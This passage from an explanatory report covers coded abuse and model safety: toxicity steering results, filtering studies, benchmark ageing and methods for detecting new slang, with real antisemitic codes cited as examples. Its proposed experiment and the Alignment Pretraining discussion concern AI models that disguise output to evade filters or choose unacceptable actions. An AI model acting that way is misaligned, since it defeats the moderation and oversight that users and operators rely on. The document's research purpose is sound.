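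Li and colleagues varied the training data, although they added openly toxic posts instead of coded ones. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each version's training data contained the same amount of C4, the filtered web text, plus a different share of 4chan posts, from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five points. They trained each version twice from different random starting points to reduce the effect of chance.

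The researchers had the models continue 3,000 opening passages from each of two collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. A program scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated the test with a prompt asking the model to be respectful, and again with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction that represents toxicity while the model is writing.

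The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts (before the slash) with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan posts (after the slash). Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so an increase is a sign of damage to its general abilities.

| Treatment | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Request in the prompt | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
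| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic with any of the treatments. The benefit peaked at about 10 per cent 4chan posts. Above that share it shrank, but the steered models were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

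The strong-steering figures exaggerate the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering damaged that model more. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering, because their losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests, with almost no extra loss.

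Developers rely on post-training more often than on steering, and the 4chan model's advantage after post-training depended on the method. After training on example answers, it was only slightly less toxic than the clean model, scoring 37.62 against 39.27 on Toxigen. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the gap was larger, at 27.45 against 38.86.

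The models also became steadily better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan posts rose. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity were, on average, only about one percentage point more accurate for the model with 25 per cent 4chan posts than for the clean model. But the most accurate classifiers improved more, and steering uses only the parts of the model where the classifiers do best.

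Training on coded text might likewise make a model disguise its output more often at first but make the habit easier to train away. This is an inference from a different kind of text. A toxic continuation also isn't evasion, because it isn't an attempt to get past anything.

### Abuse that the scoring program could miss

Li and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, a program that can miss dog whistles. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* measured this weakness by inserting the ordinary name of a group, a slur or a dog whistle into 237 templates for hateful sentences. Across the 7,665 resulting sentences, the program gave lower toxicity scores to those with dog whistles, whether the hostility was racist, antisemitic or transphobic.

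The 4chan models could be more toxic than their scores suggest. They were trained on far more coded abuse than the clean model, so they had more codes to use when steering pushed them away from openly toxic words. Any coded abuse they produced might have received a low score. So small a model seems unlikely to have replaced most of its abuse with codes, but the scores can't rule out that it replaced some. People who know 4chan's vocabulary could check by reading a sample of the steered output.

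*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, and describes how researchers have used the program both to filter training data and to grade the models trained on that data. Coded abuse that the program doesn't recognise can therefore stay in the training data, and a model can repeat it without getting a worse grade.

The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that developed the program, retrained it without publishing a record of versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored Real Toxicity Prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent. This does not affect Li and colleagues' comparisons between models if they scored all the output at about the same time. But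 nobody will be able to repeat the scoring after 31 December 2026, when the service closes, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Whether pretraining text can teach a tendency

The nearest controlled test of whether training text shapes a model's disposition used text about AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much about AI behaving badly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, the researchers added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the data, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

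The models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an acceptable and an unacceptable action. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the situations in the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| Training data | Unacceptable choices, situations covered (%) | Unacceptable choices, new situations (%) |
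|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

Pretraining text can evidently change which action a model chooses. Documents about good behaviour had a large effect, including in new situations, while those about bad behaviour had a small effect that didn't extend to new situations, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains so many stories about bad behaviour.

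Some of these differences lasted through identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose unacceptable actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues found, in which early exposure makes a tendency easier to train away. But they also report that other ways of adding the bad examples produced increases that lasted through post-training.

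Coded posts show people avoiding moderation, whereas the artificial documents described AI systems and the test asked the model to choose as an AI assistant. To learn evasion from coded posts, a model would have to apply a human habit to its own role. That seems less likely than copying a story about an AI, though articles about chatbots that dodge filters could link the two. Choosing an action from a list is also easier than disguising meaning in free writing, so even a model that picked evasion in such a test might not manage it in practice.

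### What filtering could remove

If coded text did encourage evasion, developers might try to filter it out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on biological knowledge related to weapons. The system flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list and sent them to a classifier. It kept the rest, about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents, without further checks. A stricter version removed every flagged document.

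The filtered models lacked the targeted knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But in other studies, removing toxic text hasn't reliably made models safer. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents. They doubt that it suits general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on particular facts.

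Their conjecture, applied to coded language, suggests that a filter would affect a model's knowledge and its disposition differently. A filter might well stop a model from learning what KLASP stands for, because few documents explain it. It would probably be less effective at preventing a general habit of disguising meaning, which a model could pick up from puns, euphemisms, spy novels and children's secret languages. No one has tested either prediction.

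The filter can also miss a document written entirely in code, because the document may contain none of the listed terms and so never reach the classifier. Even a model trained on filtered data could learn a code from a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use biology that had been filtered out of their training data when someone supplied it in the prompt, and a few example posts are often enough to convey what a code means.

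A filter can also remove individual tokens and keep the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked medical words and phrases in the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

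The replacement method had a larger effect than removing whole documents. After training on text filtered by replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

The researchers also trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model with placeholders in its training data refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered one, and it still answered other questions normally. Rathi and Radford think it could easily tell medical questions from others because it had hardly ever trained on medical words. They expect toxicity to be different, because a model never trained on toxic posts will still have trained on most of their words in other contexts.

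By that reasoning, many codes resemble toxic language more than medical language. "Accountant", "grape" and "camping" often appear with their ordinary meanings, and Chinese homophones often consist of common characters. A token filter would have to remove "accountant" from posts about sex work but leave it in posts about tax. Unusual spellings such as "seggs" should be easier to remove, although a model may split the word into pieces it has seen elsewhere.

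Labelling errors would make this even harder. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, though this somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. They also point out that models can learn a surprising amount from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. Similarly, a few phrases like "seggs, meaning sex" left in the training data could teach a model much of what the filter was meant to remove.

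Rathi and Radford's classifier identified medical content, but they acknowledge that text can improve an ability without openly discussing it. Crossword clues or poetry, for example, could teach a model to make good disguises for evading moderation, and a filter for coded posts would not remove them.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could answer the question by training four models on matched collections of text. They would take a large set of coded posts and make a plain version of each by replacing every code with the word it stands for. They would also gather documents that explain codes and why people use them. They would train one model with the coded posts, one with the explanations, one with both and one with neither, and keep the rest of the data identical. Models that didn't get the coded posts would get the plain versions, so that all four were trained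 on the same subjects. Models that didn't get the explanations would get other articles of the same length.

Real codes would leak into all four collections through documents the researchers overlooked. The researchers should therefore also invent some codes and put them only where the design calls for them. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* proposed that a model can learn a code's meaning from its use alone, and the model trained on the coded posts without the explanations would test this.

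To test knowledge, researchers would ask each model to explain the codes, wording each question several ways. To test ability, they would ask it to disguise words that never appeared in disguised form in its training data. Readers would then interpret the messages, and a detector would screen them. The score would be the share of messages that readers understood and the detector did not flag.

For disposition, the models would do ordinary writing tasks, such as drafting a notice for a sexual health clinic. Half the prompts would mention that a filter checks the text, and none would ask for disguise. For each model, researchers would calculate:

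shift = share of answers with codes when the prompt mentions a filter − share when it doesn't

If the model trained on coded posts uses codes in 12 per cent of its answers when the prompt mentions a filter and 11 per cent when it doesn't, it has mostly learned a style. If the figures are 12 and 2 per cent, it is responding to the filter. Mentioning a filter might make any model write differently, so researchers would compare this 10-point shift with the shift in the model that read neither coded posts nor explanations.

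Even a large shift could have an innocent explanation. A model might write "s3x" because it thinks the clinic wants its notice to get through. Some prompts should make clear that the user runs the filter and wants people to respect it. If a model still disguised words, particularly without telling the user, that would be much better evidence of a disposition to evade. People who know the codes should judge the answers, because an automatic scorer could miss disguised words.

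The researchers would run all these tests before and after identical post-training. Codes that disappeared after post-training would be a minor problem for the public, who mostly use the finished model.

The computing time needed depends mainly on the size of the models. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in less than 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or under 192 chip-hours. Training four such models twice each would take about 1,500 chip-hours, but models that small might be too weak to invent a good disguise. The models that Tice and colleagues used needed about 20,000 chip-hours each, or 160,000 for eight.

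Researchers may be able to use the larger models with less computing time. Tice and colleagues found that adding their good examples only during the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Researchers could therefore train one model nine-tenths of the way and then finish it eight times with different data. That would take about 34,000 chip-hours if computing time rises in proportion to the amount of text.

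They should also try several amounts of coded text. Nobody knows its share of commercial training data, and Li and colleagues' results show that doubling the amount of unwanted text can reverse part of its effect.

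## How quickly fixed safety tests fall behind

Old vocabulary is only one of the reasons a fixed test of coded language can mislead.

A safety test may lack coded terms from the day it comes out. DogBench, the dog-whistle benchmark, would have been less necessary if older safety tests had covered such terms.

A test's terms may also be out of date, because people have dropped them, changed their meaning or coined new ones. Word lists have the same problem, and *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hateful terms through time, criticises older lists for ignoring changes in meaning.

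Models may also have seen the test's items in training, as they may have seen published lists of dog whistles. A model can then give the right answers on the test without being able to handle similar posts outside it.

Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on a test from 2021 and 60 per cent on posts from this year. If it also does badly on 2021 posts with codes that the test left out, the test lacked coverage. If it does badly on newly written posts that use the test's own terms, it has probably memorised the test items. The test's age is the most likely explanation for the lower score only if the model does well on both.

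### Falling scores on Reddit posts

Di Bonaventura and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the effect of age. They gave 20 models English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset and asked whether each post was "respectful" or "toxic". The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and included moderation tools such as Perspective API. The posts dated from 2017 to 2022, and the researchers scored each year separately before taking the average:

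time-sensitive F1 = (F1(1) + F1(2) + … + F1(T)) / T

Here T is the number of years, in this case six. F1(t) is the average of two scores for year t, one for identifying hateful posts and one for identifying the rest. GPT-4o had the highest result, 0.708. But an average can't show whether a model is getting worse, since a model that scores 0.7 every year gets the same result as one that falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.6. The yearly scores for GPT-4o are more informative:

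| Year | F1 on hateful posts | F1 on other posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.762 | 0.737 |
| 2018 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| 2019 | 0.674 | 0.754 |
| 2020 | 0.640 | 0.759 |
| 2021 | 0.631 | 0.742 |
| 2022 | 0.603 | 0.742 |

The score on hateful posts fell by 0.159 in five years, or about 0.032 a year, while the score on other posts hardly changed. Most of the other models also got worse at identifying hateful posts. The researchers suggest that models rely too heavily on older associations, such as the original sense of "gammon", and miss newer ones.

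### A change in the mix of posts

GPT-4o's score could have fallen simply because hateful posts became rarer, which lowers precision even if a model judges each kind of post as well as before.

The results for FLAN-T5-small, a small open model, show that the mix did change. It scored zero on hateful posts every year, evidently because it called practically everything respectful. For a model like that, recall on the non-hateful posts is 1 and precision is simply their share of all posts, *q*. Its F1 on those posts is therefore

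F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

FLAN-T5-small scored 0.671 for 2017 and 0.828 for 2022, which gives *q* values of about 0.50 and 0.71. The share of hateful posts must therefore have fallen from about 50 per cent to about 29 per cent.

Another formula gives the effect on GPT-4o, with *p* for the share of hateful posts, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f)

GPT-4o's two scores for 2017 imply a recall of about 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.30. If both rates had stayed the same while *p* fell from 0.50 to 0.29, F1 would have dropped from 0.76 to about 0.63. The fall in *p* alone therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the decline in F1.

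GPT-4o's scores for 2022 imply a recall of about 81 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 36 per cent. It found about four in five hateful posts in both years, and the rest of the decline came from extra false alarms. The same calculation gives Perspective API a recall of about 35 per cent in 2017 and 34 per cent in 2022. These figures don't suggest that either system missed more of the newer hate speech.

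The published scores don't rule out a modest effect either. They are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts for 2017, compared with 719 for 2022. With only about 60 hateful posts in the 2017 sample, chance alone could easily move GPT-4o's recall by ten percentage points.

The experiment was also a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar words. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, after the last of the posts, and the other models with known cutoffs have data from 2021 or later. To test this, researchers need posts written after a model's training data end.

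### Old sentences with new words

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences, also from Reddit. The two sentences in a pair were identical except that one contained a word that had emerged between 2020 and 2023. Some of these words were new coinages, such as "long covid", and others were blends, such as "doomscrolling". A third group were old words with a new meaning, such as "ice" for vehicles with petrol or diesel engines. Because the meaning of the sentence stayed the same, a reliable model should have given both versions the same label. The researchers measured how often it didn't:

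label flip rate = pairs given two different labels / all pairs

Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10 per cent of pairs. FLAN-T5-large had the highest rate, at 16.0 per cent, while GPT-4o changed 9.4 per cent and Perspective API 2.9 per cent. A low rate can be misleading, because a model that gives every sentence the same label has a rate of zero. But Perspective API also had the best F1 on these sentences, 0.71.

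These are ordinary words that nobody invented to get past a filter, so the experiment provides little evidence about codes. It also lacked a control that swapped words for familiar synonyms, which might have changed as many labels because models can be sensitive to small changes in wording. The yearly figures are not evidence that newness was the main problem. GPT-4o changed its label on 10.4 per cent of pairs with words from 2020, 7.8 per cent for 2021 and 9.0 per cent for 2022.

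### Whether old tests still rank models correctly

Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran the 20 models on four static hate speech benchmarks as well as the time-sensitive tests, and calculated rank correlations between the two sets of results. Seven of the eight published correlations are negative, meaning that models near the top of one kind of test tended to be near the bottom of the other. The researchers conclude that high scores on static tests don't carry over to changing language.

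The published figures are too imprecise to support that conclusion. With only 20 models, all eight 90 per cent confidence intervals include zero. The interval for HateCheck and the yearly Reddit scores, for example, runs from −0.59 to 0.13.

The correlations also don't match the scores in the same paper. Ranking the models by their average yearly score and by their score on each static benchmark gives strongly positive results:

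| Static benchmark | Published correlation with the yearly test | Correlation recalculated from the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 |

Even for the Implicit Hate Corpus, the researchers' own method gives a 90 per cent interval of 0.37 to 0.83. The correlations with F1 on the sentence pairs also become positive, at 0.57 to 0.68. The researchers probably miscalculated, unless they ranked the models by something other than these scores. The static tests were a fairly good guide to how the models ranked on the dated posts.

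They were less useful for identifying the best model. Very weak models finish near the bottom of every test, which raises the correlation, but a developer usually has to choose between good models. The model that came first on HateCheck was ninth on the Reddit posts, and GPT-4o, which came first on the Reddit posts, was eleventh on the Implicit Hate Corpus. The tests' ages may not explain this, since the tests also differ in where their posts came from and what kinds of hate speech they contain.

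The model with the highest HateCheck score was one of four versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, that researchers had trained on successive rounds of Dynabench. In each round, people wrote posts designed to fool the current version, and those posts became training data for the next. The version trained on one round averaged 0.598 on the yearly Reddit test, while the versions trained on two, three and four rounds scored 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592. Additional rounds didn't improve performance on the Reddit posts, but the score on Dynabench's own test items rose from 0.58 after one round to 0.81 after four. Training on a test's style of question can raise a model's score on that test without making the model better at handling posts from elsewhere.

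### What older studies of classifiers found

Researchers had for years studied a related problem, how well classifiers trained on old posts handle newer ones. *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) trained two classifiers on older Italian tweets, including some from 2015 and 2017, and tested them on about 2,000 tweets a month from September 2018 to February 2019. All the tweets concerned immigrants, Muslims or Roma. Over those six months, F1 fell by 0.227 for AlBERTo, a language model trained on Italian tweets, and by 0.284 for a simpler classifier.

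Much of the vocabulary followed the news. In January 2019 many tweets were about the Italian government's refusal to let the rescue ship Sea-Watch into port. AlBERTo did better when the researchers trained it on tweets from the preceding months, and they estimated that its training data should be no more than about six months older than the posts it classifies. But the share of hateful tweets also fell over the period, and precision dropped while recall tended to rise. As with the Reddit posts, some of the decline in performance probably came from the change in the proportion of hateful posts.

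Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, kept the mix constant. They sorted the abusive and harmless posts in five collections by date, trained classifiers on the earliest 70 per cent of each group and tested them on the latest 15 per cent. They compared the results with a random split of the same posts, in which the classifier could learn from every period. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

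| Collection | Period covered | Random split | Split by date | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English racism and sexism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| English abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

The English collection with the largest drop changed subject partway through. Many of its later abusive tweets attacked contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show, whose names the classifier had barely seen in training. It still recognised some of these tweets when they contained a familiar word such as "girls". When the researchers removed words tied to particular topics, a stronger classifier's drop shrank from 12.9 to 9.7 points. For the Chinese collection, which showed almost no drop over eight years, researchers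 had found posts by searching for general terms such as "feminism".

Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a general language model they had not trained on the tweets. It scored 7.2 points higher on the late *My Kitchen Rules* period than on the random sample. The later tweets contained more swearing, which may have made the abuse easier to spot. So posts that are hard for a classifier trained on earlier ones can be easy for a general model.

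When Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini ran an older hate speech classifier on newer social media posts in *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), its accuracy fell from 90 to 76 per cent, a loss similar to the larger ones in the table. The old and new posts came from different collections, so they may have differed in more than age.

### New terms and newer models

The clearest evidence that a test without new terms can mislead comes from Chinese. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, built a lexicon of 974 expressions that look innocent but have acquired a toxic use. "Android", for example, can label someone as low-class, by contrast with people who own Apple phones. They tested moderation tools and language models on 490 toxic sentences containing such terms, and on a separate set of ordinary toxic and harmless posts:

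| System | Toxic sentences with new terms detected (%) | Accuracy on ordinary posts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 5.9 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 91.8 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o looks slightly better than Gemini on ordinary posts, but it misses more than five times as many toxic sentences when they use new terms. A developer who tested only on ordinary posts would not have seen this difference.

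Cui and colleagues attribute the newer models' advantage partly to more recent knowledge. One of their examples, "spring mountain philosophy", comes from China's televised New Year gala in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme against the common interest. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose training data end in October 2023, made up a meaning for it. But recency can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B detected 62.1 per cent of the toxic sentences overall, more than GPT-4o, perhaps because it learned from more Chinese text.

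If newer models learn more of the terms, a fixed list becomes easier every year. Scores will rise even if each new model is as bad as the last at handling terms coined after its own training. The list also favours well-established terms, because the researchers included only those whose toxic meaning appeared among the top Google results.

A model can sometimes work out a new term from the rest of the post. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026), researchers collected 80 tweets about opioids and 80 about other things, all containing ambiguous words such as "smack" and "blues". They then replaced those words with Pokémon names to imitate slang nobody had used before.

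Before the change, the best-performing word list, from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, found at least 95 per cent of the opioid tweets. Afterwards it found 10 per cent. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still found 59 per cent on average, and about 98 per cent of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. These tweets came from real conversations about drugs, which often contain other clues. A code in a short post without them would presumably be harder to detect.

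### How current safety suites refresh their items

Some developers have started to update their tests, though mostly for reasons other than slang. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) is a new version of a 2024 benchmark that measures how often models refuse harmful requests. A program monitors 16 sources of laws and AI policies. When it finds a risk that the benchmark doesn't cover, it proposes a new category, and language models write prompts for it. The first update added 21 categories, including the theft of AI models and faked media in elections, to the existing 314. Language models also rewrote all the old prompts.

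The update lowered the safety scores of 14 models by an average of 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1, but some fell much further. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, dropped from 0.81 to 0.62 and from fourth place to ninth. The age of the old prompts does not explain the whole drop, because the new prompts are also more realistic, and half of those in the sample begin with an appeal to authority meant to persuade the model to comply. The program tracks the law rather than online forums, so a new code word would enter the test only if a model happened to use it when writing a prompt.

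*AIR-BENCH Live* also names three well-known tests, HarmBench, WildGuard and SafetyBench, that fixed their harmful behaviours and risk categories at release. Some such tests have had later editions, but none continually rewrites its prompts. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry and research consortium MLCommons, has institutional backing that its developers say will let them keep developing it beyond what universities can support alone.

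Many safety tests have no support for regular updates. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had developed safety benchmarks in universities or companies. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. They mentioned the cost, the difficulty of getting fresh data and, in one case, not knowing whether anyone used the benchmark. The field has no agreed rules for when to revise or retire a benchmark.

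The interviewees worried more about prompts leaking than about language changing, even though the interviewers tried to keep the conversation on language change. The developer who updated his benchmark said a prompt is valid only until someone shares it, and he gives each of his datasets an estimated expiry date.

Those who worked in industry said that companies rely on internal evaluations, which draw on user logs, complaints and deliberate attempts to break the model. Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts can't show how common this practice is. If it is common, a company may notice a new code in its own logs long before the code appears in a published test. An old benchmark would then mislead outsiders, who usually can't see the internal evaluations, rather than the company.

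*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of AI evaluation, recommends updating tests on a schedule that suits how fast their subject changes, such as weekly for current events. It also advises developers to hide or rotate test items and to number each version. Hiding items prevents leaks, but their vocabulary still goes out of date. If developers replace every item to keep the vocabulary current, this year's scores become hard to compare with last year's. A test of coded language could avoid both problems by keeping a hidden set of old items and adding a dated set of new ones at each update.

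### Whether there is a general rate

The studies don't support a single yearly rate of ageing. Dividing each drop that Jin and colleagues found by the number of years the collection covers gives about 6 points a year for the English racism and sexism tweets and less than 0.1 for the Chinese sexism posts. GPT-4o lost about 3 points a year on the Reddit posts, but mostly because the mix of posts changed.

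The evidence suggests a rough order in how quickly different kinds of language go out of date. Names, hashtags and insults tied to a news story or television programme can date within months. Slang from films, livestreams and other entertainment also seems to change quickly, and Cui and colleagues found it the hardest kind for the small model they examined. General vocabulary about a group lasts much longer, as in the Chinese posts about women. Codes that people replace whenever a platform blocks them might date fastest, but a search found no study that measured how quickly a test of such codes goes out of date.

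An old test overstates a system's recall by the share of hateful posts that use new terms, multiplied by the drop in recall on those terms. Carpenter and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how large that drop might be, although they concern drugs rather than hate speech. When the slang changed, the word list's recall fell by about 0.85, while the language models' average recall could have fallen by at most 0.41. If a fifth of hateful posts used new terms, an old test would overstate the word list's recall by about 17 percentage points and the models' average recall by at most 8.

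The share of posts that use new terms is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by sampling posts at random every few months, asking people who know the communities to label them, and recording when each hateful term first appeared.

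## Whether detection can keep up with new terms

A platform can respond to new coded terms by adding them to a list, by using software that works out what a post means, or by tracking where terms start and who spreads them. Benzoni recommends tracking and expects the other two methods to fail. His evidence is an August 2026 Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) study of antisemitic vocabulary.

### Four terms that started on fringe forums

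ISD's dataset contains about 305,000 posts that its classifier judged antisemitic. They come from more than 15 platforms and forums and date from September 2025 to March 2026. About a quarter are from 4chan, but ISD kept only a fifth of what it collected there, and Benzoni thinks the true share is closer to 60 per cent. He describes four terms that have spread to different degrees:

| Term | Meaning | Spread |
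|---|---|---|
| Compounds ending in a homophobic slur | Insults for Jews and Zionists | Nearly three-quarters of uses still on 4chan |
| "Gorillion" | Mocks the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust | Steady use on forums for years, then a sharp rise on X from October 2023 |
| "Goyslop" | Processed food, supposedly pushed on non-Jews | Almost only on forums until the end of 2023, then a surge on several platforms from late 2025 |
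| "-maxxing" | Improving something as much as possible | Few Google searches before 2023, with a peak in early 2026 |

Use of "gorillion" rose sharply on X when the war in Gaza began but stayed flat on 4chan, so an outside event seems to have revived an old term. One wellness creator used "goyslop" in 37 videos in six months, and people on X now also apply it to reality television and gambling apps. The suffix "-maxxing" comes from incel forums but is harmless in itself. Extremists have since attached it to new antisemitic words, so vocabulary also moves from general slang back to the fringe.

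These histories partly undermine Benzoni's argument that lists are too slow. "Gorillion" and "goyslop" were on forums for years before they spread, so a list compiled from 4chan in 2023 could have included both. Guessing which of the many forum terms will spread is harder, and so is deciding what to do about a word once many people use it innocently. Benzoni chose terms that illustrate different stages, so his study can't show how often forum terms spread or how long that usually takes.

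### Keeping a list up to date

*HALTT*, published in November 2026, shows how much work a carefully checked list can take. The researchers wanted English words that had gained a hateful sense while keeping a neutral one, such as "snowflake" and "curry". They started with nine published lists of offensive words and narrowed them down:

| Step | Words left |
|---|---|
| Combine the nine lists | 21,263 |
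| Remove very short words, plurals and words without a suitable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Keep words with an offensive and a neutral sense that occur in both old newspapers and modern posts, but not too often | 2,503 |
| Have a small language model check the definitions without seeing the word | 522 |
| Have two larger models judge which words were hateful in the early 20th century and which are now | 23 |
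| Check the remaining words by hand | 19 |

The automated steps were unstable. When the researchers gave the definition-checking model two worked examples and added quotations to the definitions, it kept 2,427 words instead of 522. In the next step, repeated runs of the same model produced lists that overlapped by about 20 per cent on average, and runs of different models overlapped by about 5 per cent. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times and kept the words that appeared at least once in both models' lists. Five of the final 19 were words they had chosen in advance to check that the process worked.

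The method also excludes the newest terms. Every word had to appear at least four times in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964. That makes sense for studying how old words change, but it rules out newly coined words such as "goyslop". The modern posts end in 2024, almost two years before publication. A platform that accepted a rougher list could produce it much faster.

Ali and colleagues tried a faster method. They started with 749 toxic words and had software suggest others that people used in similar contexts. They rejected 36 per cent of the suggestions by hand, and their longest list had 1,433 words. With that list, one simple classifier's accuracy rose from 79 to 85 per cent. But the test posts dated from 2016 and 2017, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the method would help with later terms.

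Platforms can't always block a coded term once they have found it. In 2016, 4chan users began replacing slurs with the names of technology companies, such as "Google" and "Skype", to confuse Google's moderation software. Ali and colleagues argue that their method would detect this kind of substitution, because the names would appear in the same contexts as the slurs. That is plausible, but blocking the word "Google" would also block ordinary references to the company.

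Carpenter and colleagues measured the same problem with drug slang. A word list that included "smack" would have flagged all 5,895 tweets containing the word, though only 28 were about opioids. GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 and flagged only five others, all of which the human labeller had been unsure about. A list of ambiguous words is therefore more useful for choosing which posts a model should read than for deciding which posts to remove.

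### Searching for terms that no list contains

*Making FETCH! Happen*, from 2024, tested whether software could discover dog whistles. The researchers gave each system a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and asked it to find the rest. One collection had 16,000 Reddit posts, each containing a dog whistle. Another had about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and the last had 7 million tweets. They scored the systems with a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

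F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

No earlier method scored above 6 out of 100 on any collection. The researchers' own system, EarShot, first found posts similar in meaning to those with known dog whistles, then picked out suspicious terms. Its best score was 23 on Reddit but less than 5 on the tweets. One version found 60 per cent of the missing dog whistles in the tweets, but fewer than 1 per cent of its suggestions were correct. A more cautious version got 10 per cent of its suggestions right but found only 1.5 per cent of the missing dog whistles.

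The true precision was probably higher, because the scoring treated a real dog whistle as a mistake if it wasn't on the researchers' list. But about one in seven of the tweets contained a known dog whistle, far more than in an ordinary feed, where precision would probably be lower. EarShot also tended to find older terms and miss newer ones such as "jogger", a racist code from 2020. It used language models that were small even for 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

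Discovering a term is easier than finding every post that uses it, because a moderator may need only one example. If a system flags each post with probability *r*, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* posts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Carpenter and colleagues' models found 59 per cent of drug tweets with invented slang. At that rate, a model has a 93 per cent chance of catching at least one of three posts that use a new term. Even a system that flags only one such post in ten has an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one after 20 posts. The chances are lower if posts with the new term all lack the same clues that the models use to detect them. Carpenter and colleagues suggest using a few flagged posts to find a new term, which researchers can then search for or add to a list.

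### Detecting what a post means

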